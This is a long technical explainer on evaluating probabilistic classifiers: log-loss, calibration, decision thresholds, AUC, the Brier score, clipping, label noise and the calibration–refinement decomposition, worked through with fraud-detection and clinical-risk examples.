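# Log-loss, calibration and the reliability of predicted probabilities in high-stakes classifiers

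## Predicted probabilities, decision thresholds and common performance measures

A probabilistic classifier outputs a probability for each possible class instead of only a label. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, and payment companies use them to estimate the chance that a card transaction is fraudulent. Both problems have a positive class (the disease, the fraud) and a negative class, so the model only needs to output the probability p of the positive class, and the negative class has probability 1 − p. Log-loss evaluates these probabilities directly. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Of the more familiar measures, accuracy and F1 evaluate the labels derived from these probabilities, and AUC evaluates the rankings.

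A risk calculator may give a patient a 12% chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years, but using that probability to decide on treatment requires a threshold. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets it at 10%. Under NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2015), updated in 2025, doctors offer adults at or above that risk a high-intensity statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, after discussing its risks and benefits. The standard therefore calls for offering the drug to a patient at 12% but not to one at 8%. American cardiologists use lower thresholds. A 2026 guideline, summarised in Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, recommends lipid-lowering treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%. An 8% risk from the American equations is not equivalent to 8% from the British calculator, because the equations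 differ and predict a different set of events.

A card payment goes through the same two steps. Suppose a model gives a payment a 4% probability of fraud. About 1 in every 1,000 payments is fraudulent, according to *How we built it*, an account by the payment company Stripe of its fraud detection system, Radar. A payment at 4% is therefore about forty times as risky as average, but 24 out of 25 such payments are genuine if the probability is right. A company would let the payment through if it blocked only those above 20%, but would stop it if the threshold were 2%. Radar uses a score from 0 to 99, which Stripe does not present as a percentage chance of fraud. By default, it blocks payments that score 75 or more and labels those that score 65 to 74 as elevated risk. In the examples in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar blocked a payment that scored 92, sent one that scored 68 to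 manual review and allowed one that scored 23.

The decision threshold, written t, is the probability above which an action is taken. Whether a case exactly at t counts as above it is a matter of convention. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates estimating a probability from deciding how to act on it. In its example, estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, and deciding whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. Software can hide this distinction by applying a threshold automatically. When a user requests a label instead of a probability, scikit-learn uses 0.5 by default, far from the thresholds in the statin standard and the American guideline.

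### Base rate, odds and log-odds

The base rate, usually called prevalence in medicine, is the share of positive cases in a population. It varies widely between applications. It is about 0.1% for fraud in Stripe's payments and 49% for malignancy in a group of women awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour, discussed below.

Odds express a probability p as the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities, p / (1 − p). A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or one positive case for every nine negative ones. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

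| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1:99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1:19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −2.20 |
| 40% | 2:3 | −0.41 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 2.20 |

Log-odds are symmetric around 50% and spread out the ends of the probability scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.31 to the log-odds, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for a binary outcome, works on this scale by adding a weighted contribution from each input, then converts the total to a probability. Odds also make it easy to see how far the evidence has moved a case from the base rate. The payment at 4% has odds of 1:24, compared with 1:999 for payments in general, so the evidence has multiplied its odds by about 42.

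### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A threshold turns each probability into a yes or a no, and the confusion table counts the cases in each of the four resulting categories. Positive cases above the threshold are true positives (TP), and those below it are false negatives (FN). Negative cases above the threshold are false positives (FP), and those below it are true negatives (TN).

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, from an online guide to machine learning for card fraud, works through a set of ten payments, two of them fraudulent. Here they are in order of predicted probability, with letters added:

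| Payment | Predicted probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | fraud |
| B | 0.45 | genuine |
| C | 0.40 | genuine |
| D | 0.35 | fraud |
| E, F, G | 0.20 each | genuine |
| H, I | 0.10 each | genuine |
| J | 0.00 | genuine |

With the threshold at 0.3, the rule flags A, B, C and D. Two of those are frauds and two are genuine, and the six payments below the line are all genuine:

| | Fraud | Genuine |
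|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 (TP) | 2 (FP) |
| Not flagged | 0 (FN) | 6 (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the rule labels correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), here 8/10. Precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flagged cases that are positive, TP / (TP + FP), here 2/4. Recall, also called sensitivity or true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that the rule flags, TP / (TP + FN), here 2/2.

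F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two numbers than an ordinary average does. With precision at 0.5 and recall at 1, the ordinary average is 0.75, while F1 is 0.67. The second form of the formula shows that F1 does not depend on true negatives.

All four measures belong to a threshold as much as to a model. The same ten probabilities give different values as the line moves:

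| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.80 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

At a threshold of 1 the rule flags nothing, so precision would be zero divided by zero.

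*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Surgeons can use this probability to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is advanced surgery at probabilities of 10% or more. At that threshold, ADNEX classified 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. It classified the other 316 as low-risk, of whom 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 a benign one. Accuracy was 0.79 (710/894), precision 0.72 (414/578), recall 0.95 (414/434) and F1 0.82.

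Precision is the share of women in the high-risk group who have cancer, about 72%, so a patient who learns that she is in that group can read it as her chance of having cancer. Recall cannot be applied to a patient who has not yet been diagnosed, because it is the share of women known to have cancer whom the model had classified as high-risk.

### The ROC curve and AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a classifier performs at every threshold. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), on the horizontal axis. With a threshold above 0.90, the rule flags none of the ten payments, so the curve starts at (0, 0). Lowering the threshold past A flags one of the two frauds and moves the curve up to (0, 0.5). Lowering it past B and C flags two of the eight genuine payments and moves the curve right to (0.25, 0.5). D is the other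 fraud, so flagging it moves the curve up to (0.25, 1). The remaining six payments are genuine, so flagging them moves the curve right to (1, 1).

AUC is the area under this curve. For the ten payments, that area is a strip 0.25 wide and 0.5 high plus a block 0.75 wide and 1 high, so the AUC is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875.

The same number can be read more directly as the probability that a random positive case is scored above a random negative one, a definition the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* also gives. Two frauds and eight genuine payments form 16 pairs of one fraud and one genuine payment. Payment A, a fraud, scores higher than all eight genuine payments. Payment D, the other fraud, scores higher than six of them but lower than B and C. The fraud therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which is again 0.875. A tied pair counts as half.

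The two calculations agree because each genuine payment moves the curve one-eighth to the right, at a height equal to the share of frauds ranked above it, and so adds to the area the share of all pairs in which a fraud ranks above that payment. Statisticians used this count long before machine learning adopted it. They call it the Mann–Whitney U statistic and use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with showing that AUC equals U divided by the product of the numbers of positive and negative cases. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so in about 91% of the 199,640 possible pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher predicted probability.

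AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model's outputs separate positive from negative cases. It depends only on the order of the outputs, not their numerical values.

### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of patients with an estimated risk of 10%: if the estimates are calibrated, 10 in 100 of those patients have or develop the disease. In symbols, for every value p that the model outputs,

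P(outcome is positive | predicted probability = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single patient either develops the disease or does not, and neither outcome shows that a prediction of 10% was wrong. Calibration also does not determine a unique correct probability for each person. Suppose a simple model gives 1,000 people a risk of 10%, and 100 of them fall ill. A second model with more information gives 500 of them a risk of 5% and the other 500 a risk of 15%, and 25 people in the first group and 75 in the second fall ill. Both models are calibrated, although no person receives the same probability from both.

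A calibrated model can still be useless. If a model gives each of the ten payments a probability of 0.20, the base rate, it is perfectly calibrated on them because exactly 20% are frauds. But all 16 pairs of a fraud and a legitimate payment are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. Any threshold below 0.20 flags every payment and any threshold above it flags none, which a company could do without a model.

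Conversely, a model can rank every case correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose 200 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and a model gives every fraud a 4% probability of being fraudulent and every genuine payment 1%. Each fraud scores higher than each genuine payment, so the AUC is 1. Yet every probability is wrong, because all the payments at 4% are frauds and none of those at 1% are. A rule that blocks payments above 10% would stop nothing, though a threshold of 2% would separate the frauds from the genuine payments without error. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives a milder example, in which two kinds of patient have predicted risks of 7% and 1% but observed risks of 70% and 10%. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with the ADNEX model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman almost certain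 to have cancer would fall below the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

### Probabilities, rankings and actions

A classifier's probabilities, ranking and decisions therefore need to be assessed separately. Small changes to the ten payments, with the threshold at 0.3, show why. Raising payment A, a fraud, from 0.90 to 0.99 changes its probability but not the ranking or the list of flagged payments. Lowering payment C, which is genuine, from 0.40 to 0.32 puts it below the fraud D and raises the AUC from 14/16 to 15/16, but the rule still flags the same four payments. Lowering D from 0.35 to 0.25 in the original list leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but D falls below the threshold, so the rule misses the fraud and recall falls from 1 to 0.5.

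ADNEX also performed unevenly across ranking, probabilities and decisions. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low on average. They added up to about 353 expected malignancies, while 434 women had one. A threshold of 10% would have sent 414 women with cancer to advanced surgery and missed 20, but it would also have sent 164 women with benign tumours to the same surgery. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the confusion table gives only the number of errors.

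## What log-loss rewards and penalises

Log-loss gives every prediction a penalty and averages the penalties. With the outcome y coded 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the penalty for a predicted probability p is

L(y, p) = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is −ln p for a positive case and −ln(1 − p) for a negative case. The loss is 0 if the model gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

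For the ten payments used earlier, the penalties are:

| Payment | Predicted probability of fraud | Outcome | Probability given to that outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | fraud | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.45 | genuine | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| C | 0.40 | genuine | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| D | 0.35 | fraud | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| E, F, G | 0.20 each | genuine | 0.80 each | 0.223 each |
| H, I | 0.10 each | genuine | 0.90 each | 0.105 each |
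| J | 0.00 | genuine | 1.00 | 0 |

They add up to 3.144, so the log-loss is 0.314. A third of the total comes from payment D, which was fraudulent but had been given only a 35% probability of fraud by the model.

Multiplying the ten probabilities in the fourth column gives 0.0431. If the payments are independent, this is the probability the model gave to the whole set of outcomes, and −ln 0.0431 is again 3.144. Statisticians call this joint probability the likelihood, and *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) describes log-loss as a negative log-likelihood. Among models tested on the same data, the one with the lowest log-loss gave the outcomes the highest probability. Raising e to the power −0.314 gives 0.73, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities.

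With more than two classes, the model outputs a probability for each class, and the log-loss over N cases is

−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the class to which case i turned out to belong and pᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to that class. Suppose a model gives a tumour a 70% chance of being benign, 20% of being borderline and 10% of being malignant. If the tumour proves to be borderline, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, however the model divided the other 80%.

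### The cost of a confident error

| Probability given to the outcome that occurred | Penalty | Equivalent number of cases at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 21.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 43.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 65.6 |

One outcome that the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds as much to the total log-loss as about 66 outcomes that it gave 0.9. Each tenfold reduction in the probability adds 2.303 to the penalty. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds as much as lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001, although the first change is nine percentage points and the second is 0.9. Log-loss depends on ratios between probabilities, a property that *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) attributes to the logarithm.

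### Why the true probability has the lowest expected loss

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Some plausible scores are not proper, such as absolute loss, the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives a lower, and therefore better, expected loss of 0.30. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that the best report under absolute loss is always 1 for events more likely than not and 0 for events less likely than not.

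Log-loss is strictly proper, and the proof needs only one derivative. Suppose a case is positive with probability q and the model reports p. The expected penalty is

R(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its derivative is

R′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

Between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the derivative has the sign of p − q. The expected penalty therefore falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards, so its only minimum is at p = q. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats q = 1 and q = 0 separately. When q = 1, the expected penalty is −ln p, which is zero only at p = 1, and the case q = 0 mirrors it. For several classes, Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, derive the same result from Gibbs' inequality, which states that −Σ qₖ ln pₖ is smallest when every pₖ equals qₖ. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*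 (2024), when there are three or more classes, log-loss and its rescaled versions are the only proper scores that depend solely on the probability of the class that occurred.

If an event's true probability is 0.7, the expected log-loss is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.765 for a forecast of 0.9. Over 100 such cases, the event happens in about 70. Forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the log-loss by 0.251 in each of those, or 17.6 in total. It raises the log-loss by 1.099 in each of the other 30, or 33.0 in total. The net increase is 15.4 over the 100 cases, or 0.154 per case.

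This excess has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Subtracting the expected penalty for reporting q from the expected penalty for reporting p gives

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra log-loss per case from reporting p when events happen with probability q. The formula takes the ratio of the true to the reported probability for each outcome, then averages the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often each outcome happens. The divergence is zero only if p equals q. It is also asymmetric, because reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 adds 0.154 to the average log-loss, while reporting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 adds 0.116.

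The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the event, the part of the expected loss that comes from the event's uncertainty. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that entropy does not depend on the model, so minimising log-loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over a whole dataset, log-loss splits similarly into calibration error and refinement error.

### Why models train on log-loss

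Like logistic regression, most neural network classifiers first compute a log-odds value z and then convert it to the probability p. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so the size of each step depends on how fast the loss changes with z. For a case with outcome y, the loss changes with p at the rate (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two cancels the denominator:

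dL/dz = p − y

The gradient of log-loss with respect to the log-odds is the prediction minus the outcome, so larger errors produce larger corrections. Payment D was fraudulent and had a predicted fraud probability of 0.35, so its gradient is −0.65 and a training step raises the log-odds. Payment B was genuine and had a predicted fraud probability of 0.45, so its gradient is 0.45 and the step lowers the log-odds.

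Unlike log-loss, accuracy and squared error have little or no gradient when a model is confidently wrong. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The gradient of squared error with respect to the log-odds is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to the wrong label. If a model gives a genuine payment a 0.999 probability of fraud, this gradient is 0.002, whereas the gradient of log-loss is 0.999.

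Log-loss is also convex in the log-odds, because its second derivative, p(1 − p), is always positive. In logistic regression the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, although the gradient is still simple. Log-loss is also strictly proper, so minimising it leads to the true probabilities given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, as Buja and colleagues explain. With limited data, a flexible model can also lower its training loss by pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 for cases it has memorised, and its probabilities for new cases may then be far too extreme.

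### Comparison with the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, (p − y)². If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so the Brier score is also strictly proper. The penalty for a single prediction cannot exceed 1. A prediction of 0.99 for an event that does not occur receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log-loss. Changing the prediction to 0.999 raises the Brier penalty only to 0.998, but raises the log-loss penalty to 6.9.

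The Brier score can be harsher than log-loss on a confident error, relative to its penalty for a good prediction. A prediction of 0.9 that comes true has a Brier penalty of only 0.01, so the score penalises an event that happens after being given a probability of 0.001 as much as 100 such predictions, compared with 66 under log-loss. The scores differ most in how they treat changes in probability near 0 and 1. For small errors, *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the expected excess loss as half the squared error multiplied by a factor that is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for log-loss, where q is the true probability. The log-loss factor is 4 when q is 50% and 101 when q is 1%. Reporting a probability that is 0.1 percentage points too high therefore adds over 20 times as much expected log-loss at 1% as at 50%, but adds the same amount to the expected Brier score at both.

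Log-loss also penalises overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises both equally. When the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 each add 0.04 to the expected Brier score, but they add 0.082 and 0.154 respectively to the expected log-loss. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, the less confident one always has the better expected log-loss.

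For rare events, this means log-loss penalises underestimating the risk more heavily than overestimating it. If a payment has a true fraud probability of 0.1%, forecasts of 0.01% and 0.19% are equally far from the truth and equally bad under the Brier score, but the lower forecast has more than five times the excess log-loss. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which compares the scores for similarly rare events, recommends choosing between them according to the task, with the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

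### Should the penalty be unbounded?

The case for an unbounded penalty rests on applications where the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one matters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the log score for these because it gives forecasters a reason to think carefully before reporting a probability near zero. For example, a screening programme that tests millions of people would miss a hundred times as many patients in a group with a risk of 1 in 1,000 as in an equally large group with a risk of 1 in 100,000. The Brier score is almost the same for both forecasts, even when the disease is present.

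When an event does not occur, log-loss also penalises a small forecast probability more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a small forecast p is about p under log-loss and p² under the Brier score. Suppose the forecast for the t-th case is t^(−0.6), starting from the second case. Over a million cases, these forecasts imply about 625 events. If none occurs, the forecasts are plainly wrong. The total log-loss is then about 628 and keeps growing as cases accumulate, but the total Brier penalty is about 4 and never reaches 5. The theoretical argument in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (2015) uses forecasts of this form to show that log-loss can reveal a forecaster's failure when the Brier score would not.

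Many decisions, however, do not depend on such differences. If surgeons choose advanced surgery when the risk of malignancy is at least 10%, a patient with cancer receives the same conservative operation whether the model gave her a risk of 1% or 0.01%, but the log-loss for her case is 4.6 higher with the second prediction. Buja and colleagues attribute this to the weight that log-loss places on decision thresholds near 0 and 1, and report that heavy reliance on extreme probabilities has caused problems in logistic regression.

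An unbounded penalty may also change how people forecast. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) speculates that trainees who lose huge numbers of points on a few confident errors become afraid to give high probabilities. That would be an overreaction, since under a strictly proper score they get the best expected result by reporting their real estimate.

Some researchers report both scores instead of choosing one. Dankwa, Plummer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, which compared five models that predict infection with a stomach bacterium from antibody measurements. They made the Brier score their main measure and added log-loss and AUC because each measure has a weakness. They write that the Brier score responds little to small changes in extreme predictions, while critics of log-loss consider it too sensitive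 to negligible differences between small probabilities.

### Predictions of exactly 0 or 1

If a model gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens, its log-loss on the whole dataset is infinite, however good its other predictions are. The model gave payment J a 0.00 probability of fraud, which added nothing to the log-loss because the payment was genuine. If it had been fraudulent, the log-loss of the ten payments would have been infinite instead of 0.314.

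Such predictions usually come from small samples. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and uses the share of positive cases in each leaf as the predicted probability. In an example that *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) takes from earlier work on trees, a leaf with five training cases, all of one class, gives that class a probability of 1. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary case of each class, which reduces the probability to 6/7, or 0.86. Obregon's own method applies smoothing to simple rules extracted from large collections of trees. Compared with an earlier method that used raw frequencies, it reduced log-loss by a median of 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for gradient boosting, two common ways of combining trees.

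A larger sample makes the problem rarer but does not remove it in theory. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) considers a forecaster who observes n outcomes and reports the observed frequency. If the true probability is 0.3, ten observations all come out the same about 2.8% of the time, and the forecaster then reports 0 or 1. With 100 observations, the chance falls to about 3 in 10^16. The chance is never zero, so the expected log-loss is infinite at every sample size.

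Software hides these infinities by clipping, which moves any probability below a small limit up to it and any probability above one minus the limit down to that value. The limit then determines the largest possible penalty:

| Clipping limit | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 10^(−6) | 13.8 |
| 1.2 × 10^(−7), machine precision for 32-bit numbers | 15.9 |
| 10^(−15) | 34.5 |
| 2.2 × 10^(−16), machine precision for 64-bit numbers | 36.0 |

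According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* clipped predictions at 10^(−15) by default before version 1.2 and has used machine precision since then, so the maximum penalty now depends on the number format of the predictions. Suppose that the model gave a probability of 0 to the actual outcome in one case in 1,000. Those cases add 0.016 to the log-loss if the predictions are 32-bit numbers and 0.036 if they are 64-bit numbers. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a limit of 10^(−6), under which they would add 0.014. A log-loss computed from predictions of 0 or 1 therefore needs to be reported with its clipping limit.

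Clipping predicted probabilities to fixed limits has little effect on properness. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that the true probability still has the lowest expected loss if it lies within the limits, and that otherwise the nearest limit does. Capping the penalty instead is riskier because it can reward overconfidence. With a cap of 4.6, a forecaster who believes an event has a 99.5% chance gets a lower expected loss by reporting 100%, which incurs no loss if the event occurs and the same capped loss of 4.6 if it does not. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) therefore favours mixing a small fixed probability for every outcome into the prediction and leaving the score unchanged.

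### Wrong labels and a few dominant cases

Log-loss can penalise a good prediction heavily if the label is wrong. If a model correctly gives a genuine payment a 0.01% chance of fraud and someone records the payment as fraudulent, the penalty is 9.2. Ten such labels among 10,000 payments add 0.0092 to the average log-loss.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, worked out how wrong labels change the best strategy. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a share η of labels is flipped at random. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities then has an expected log-loss of 1/2 + η. The forecaster can do better by keeping every report between t and 1 − t, and the best value is t = 2η / (1 + 2η). With 5% of labels wrong, t is 9.1%, and the expected log-loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain is small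 because few true probabilities in this example are extreme. Wrong labels matter more in disease screening or fraud detection, where most true probabilities are extreme.

Log-loss is still proper when some labels are wrong, but its expected value is lowest when the prediction matches the probability of a positive recorded label. If each label is flipped with probability η, an event with true probability q is recorded as positive with probability η + (1 − 2η)q. If 1% of labels are flipped and the true risk is 0.1%, the prediction with the lowest expected log-loss is about 1.1%, eleven times the true risk.

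Even with perfect labels, a few cases can dominate the average. Suppose two models each predict 1,000 outcomes:

| | Probability given to the outcome in 990 cases | Probability given to the outcome in 10 cases | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.148 | 0.010 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.018 |

Model 2 has the better log-loss and Model 1 has the better Brier score, while both are 99% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. Ten cases account for 93% of Model 1's log-loss. Sorting the cases by penalty finds these ten, which are worth checking before choosing between the models because they could be real failures, wrong labels or data errors.

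### Reading a value against the base rate

A log-loss of 0.30 means little by itself. The natural comparison is the base-rate model, which ignores all information about individual cases and gives each one the base rate b. Its log-loss is the entropy of the base rate:

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

A model that predicts the base rate for every case has a log-loss of 0.693 at a base rate of 50%, 0.500 at 20% and 0.325 at 10%, and the value keeps falling as positive cases become rarer. A log-loss of 0.30 is less than half this reference value at a base rate of 50%, but only 8% below it at 10%. Raw values from datasets with different base rates therefore cannot be compared. A hospital where 10% of patients have a disease will usually report a lower log-loss than one where half do, even if its model is much less informative.

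Dividing the log-loss by the reference value removes this effect. For the ten payments, two of which were frauds, the ratio is 0.314/0.500 = 0.63. Ferrer and Ramos call this ratio normalised cross-entropy. A ratio above 1 means the model does worse than the base-rate model, and they advise recalibrating such a model or replacing it with the base rate. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) calls the same ratio normalised entropy and uses it because base rates in industrial data vary between tasks and over time.

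The names can mislead because some authors report one minus the ratio. *Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (2022), which describes a competition to predict clicks and sales from online advertisements, defines normalised cross-entropy as the share by which a model reduces the reference value, so higher is better. By that definition, the score for the ten payments is 0.37. The scikit-learn function *d2_log_loss_score* returns the same quantity.

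The Brier score needs a similar correction, because its reference value, b(1 − b) for a base rate b, is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions at each rate. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions scores 0.125 overall. A second forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, at about 0.10. An average over mixed groups can therefore hide excellent predictions in the group with the lower base rate.

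Normalising corrects only for the base rate. The same model can have different ratios at two hospitals with equal base rates if one hospital's patients are harder to diagnose. The safest comparison is between models tested on the same cases, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend using both scores this way.

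## How log-loss splits into calibration error and refinement error

The split of expected log-loss into entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence also works for a whole dataset, after sorting the cases by predicted probability. Suppose a model gives a group of people the same probability p, and a share c of them turn out to be positive. Their average log-loss is

−c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p) = D(c‖p) + H(c)

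where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. Averaging over all groups, weighted by their size, gives

log-loss = average of D(c‖p) + average of H(c)

The first term, the calibration error, is zero only if the observed frequency c equals the prediction p in every group. The second term, the refinement error, is the entropy that remains among cases with the same output. It is zero only if every group contains only positive cases or only negative ones. Refinement error depends on which cases share an output, not on the numerical value of that output.

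Two earlier examples show the extremes of this split. One model gave a fraud probability of 4% to all 200 frauds among 1,000 payments and 1% to all the genuine payments. Its log-loss of 0.652 is entirely calibration error, because it gave each probability to only one class. A model that gives every payment the base rate of 20% has a log-loss of 0.500, which is entirely refinement error. The second model has the lower log-loss, although only the first can separate frauds from genuine payments.

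Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the split holds for every strictly proper score and any finite number of classes, and credited DeGroot and Fienberg with the binary case. For the Brier score, the calibration error is the average of (p − c)² and the refinement error is the average of c(1 − c). With several classes, p and c become lists of probabilities, and each group contains the cases for which the model predicted the same full list.

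Bröcker also writes the refinement error as a difference. If b is the base rate, then

log-loss = H(b) − average of D(c‖b) + average of D(c‖p)

The middle term, called resolution, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the base rate. Since H(b) is the log-loss of the base-rate model, a classifier beats that model only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error.

### Grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty

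Refinement error has two sources. People who get the same output from the classifier may have different risks, and the outcome may be uncertain even for someone whose risk is known exactly. In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) call the first grouping loss and the second irreducible loss.

Let q be a person's true risk given everything in the model's input data. If the model reported c for everyone in a group, a person with risk q would have an expected log-loss of D(q‖c) + H(q). The average over the group is H(c), because c is the average of the true risks. Therefore

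H(c) = average of D(q‖c) + average of H(q)

and the whole log-loss is the sum of calibration error, grouping loss and irreducible uncertainty.

Suppose 1,000 people belong to two equal groups with true disease risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and a model predicts a risk of 0.15 for everyone. About 50 people in the first group and 250 in the second develop the disease, so the observed frequency among people given a prediction of 0.15 is about 0.3.

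| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | D(0.3‖0.15) | 0.072 |
| Grouping loss | average of D(0.1‖0.3) = 0.116 and D(0.5‖0.3) = 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | average of H(0.1) = 0.325 and H(0.5) = 0.693 | 0.509 |
| Log-loss | −0.3 ln 0.15 − 0.7 ln 0.85 | 0.683 |

Recalibrating the model changes its output from 0.15 to 0.3 and lowers the log-loss to 0.611. The model is then perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the people given a 30% risk develop the disease. Yet 30% is wrong for every individual, because the true risk is 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half. No further remapping can help, because the model gave both groups the same output, and any function of that output will also give them the same risk.

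*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows the same limit in a simulation where the true risk depended on two variables. The simulation computed the components of the Brier score for three models. Recalibration brought each model's calibration error close to zero but left its grouping loss almost unchanged. Grouping loss was much lower for a model that used both variables than for one that used a single variable, and rounding the outputs to a few values increased it.

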